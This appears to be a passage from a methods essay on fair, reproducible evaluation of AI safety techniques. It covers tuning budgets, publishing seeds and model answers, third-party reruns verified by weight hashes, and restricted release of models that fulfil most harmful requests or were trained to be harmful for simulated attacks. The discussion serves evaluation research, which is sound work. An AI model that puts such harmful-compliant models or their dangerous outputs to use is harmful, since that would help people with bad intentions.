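The better version needs 36 tuning runs and 22 final runs. At 192 GPU-hours each, that is about 11,100 GPU-hours, or 29 times the compute of the original two runs. A group without that much compute can still treat the methods equally by cutting the new method's trials to match the baseline's. Two trials each would be fairer than 20 for the new method and two for the baseline, although a small search can still miss the best setting for a sensitive method.

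Small models need far less computing time than large ones. Alderete and colleagues spent $88.60 on 109 hours of rented GPU time for their whole study, including pilots and follow-ups. Saving the settings and predictions costs almost nothing at any scale.

Companies that can't publish their training code or weights can still publish the number of seeds and tuning trials for each method, and they can store the models' answers. Outsiders with access to the answers can try another judge, read the disputed cases and run a paired test, but they can't try another prompt template. If the answers contain dangerous instructions, the company could restrict access to them and publish only the judge's label for each request. Outsiders could still use the labels to run a paired test, but they couldn't try another judge.

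An outside group could also rerun the evaluation on the company's systems. The company would first publish a hash of each model's weights, so that it couldn't substitute a different model. The evaluators should also test the baseline, with the same package and judge. This would confirm the two scores but wouldn't show whether the baseline had been tuned properly. Checking the tuning requires access to the tuning records or a new training run.

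The added risk of releasing a model that fulfils 75% of harmful requests depends on what is already public. If the baseline started from an open model that is just as compliant, releasing it gives little new help to someone with bad intentions. The risk is greater if researchers trained the model to be harmful for a simulated attack, or if training gave it dangerous knowledge. In those cases, they could give the weights only to vetted groups. The NeurIPS checklist allows this, since it has a question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models and doesn't require authors to publish the weights.
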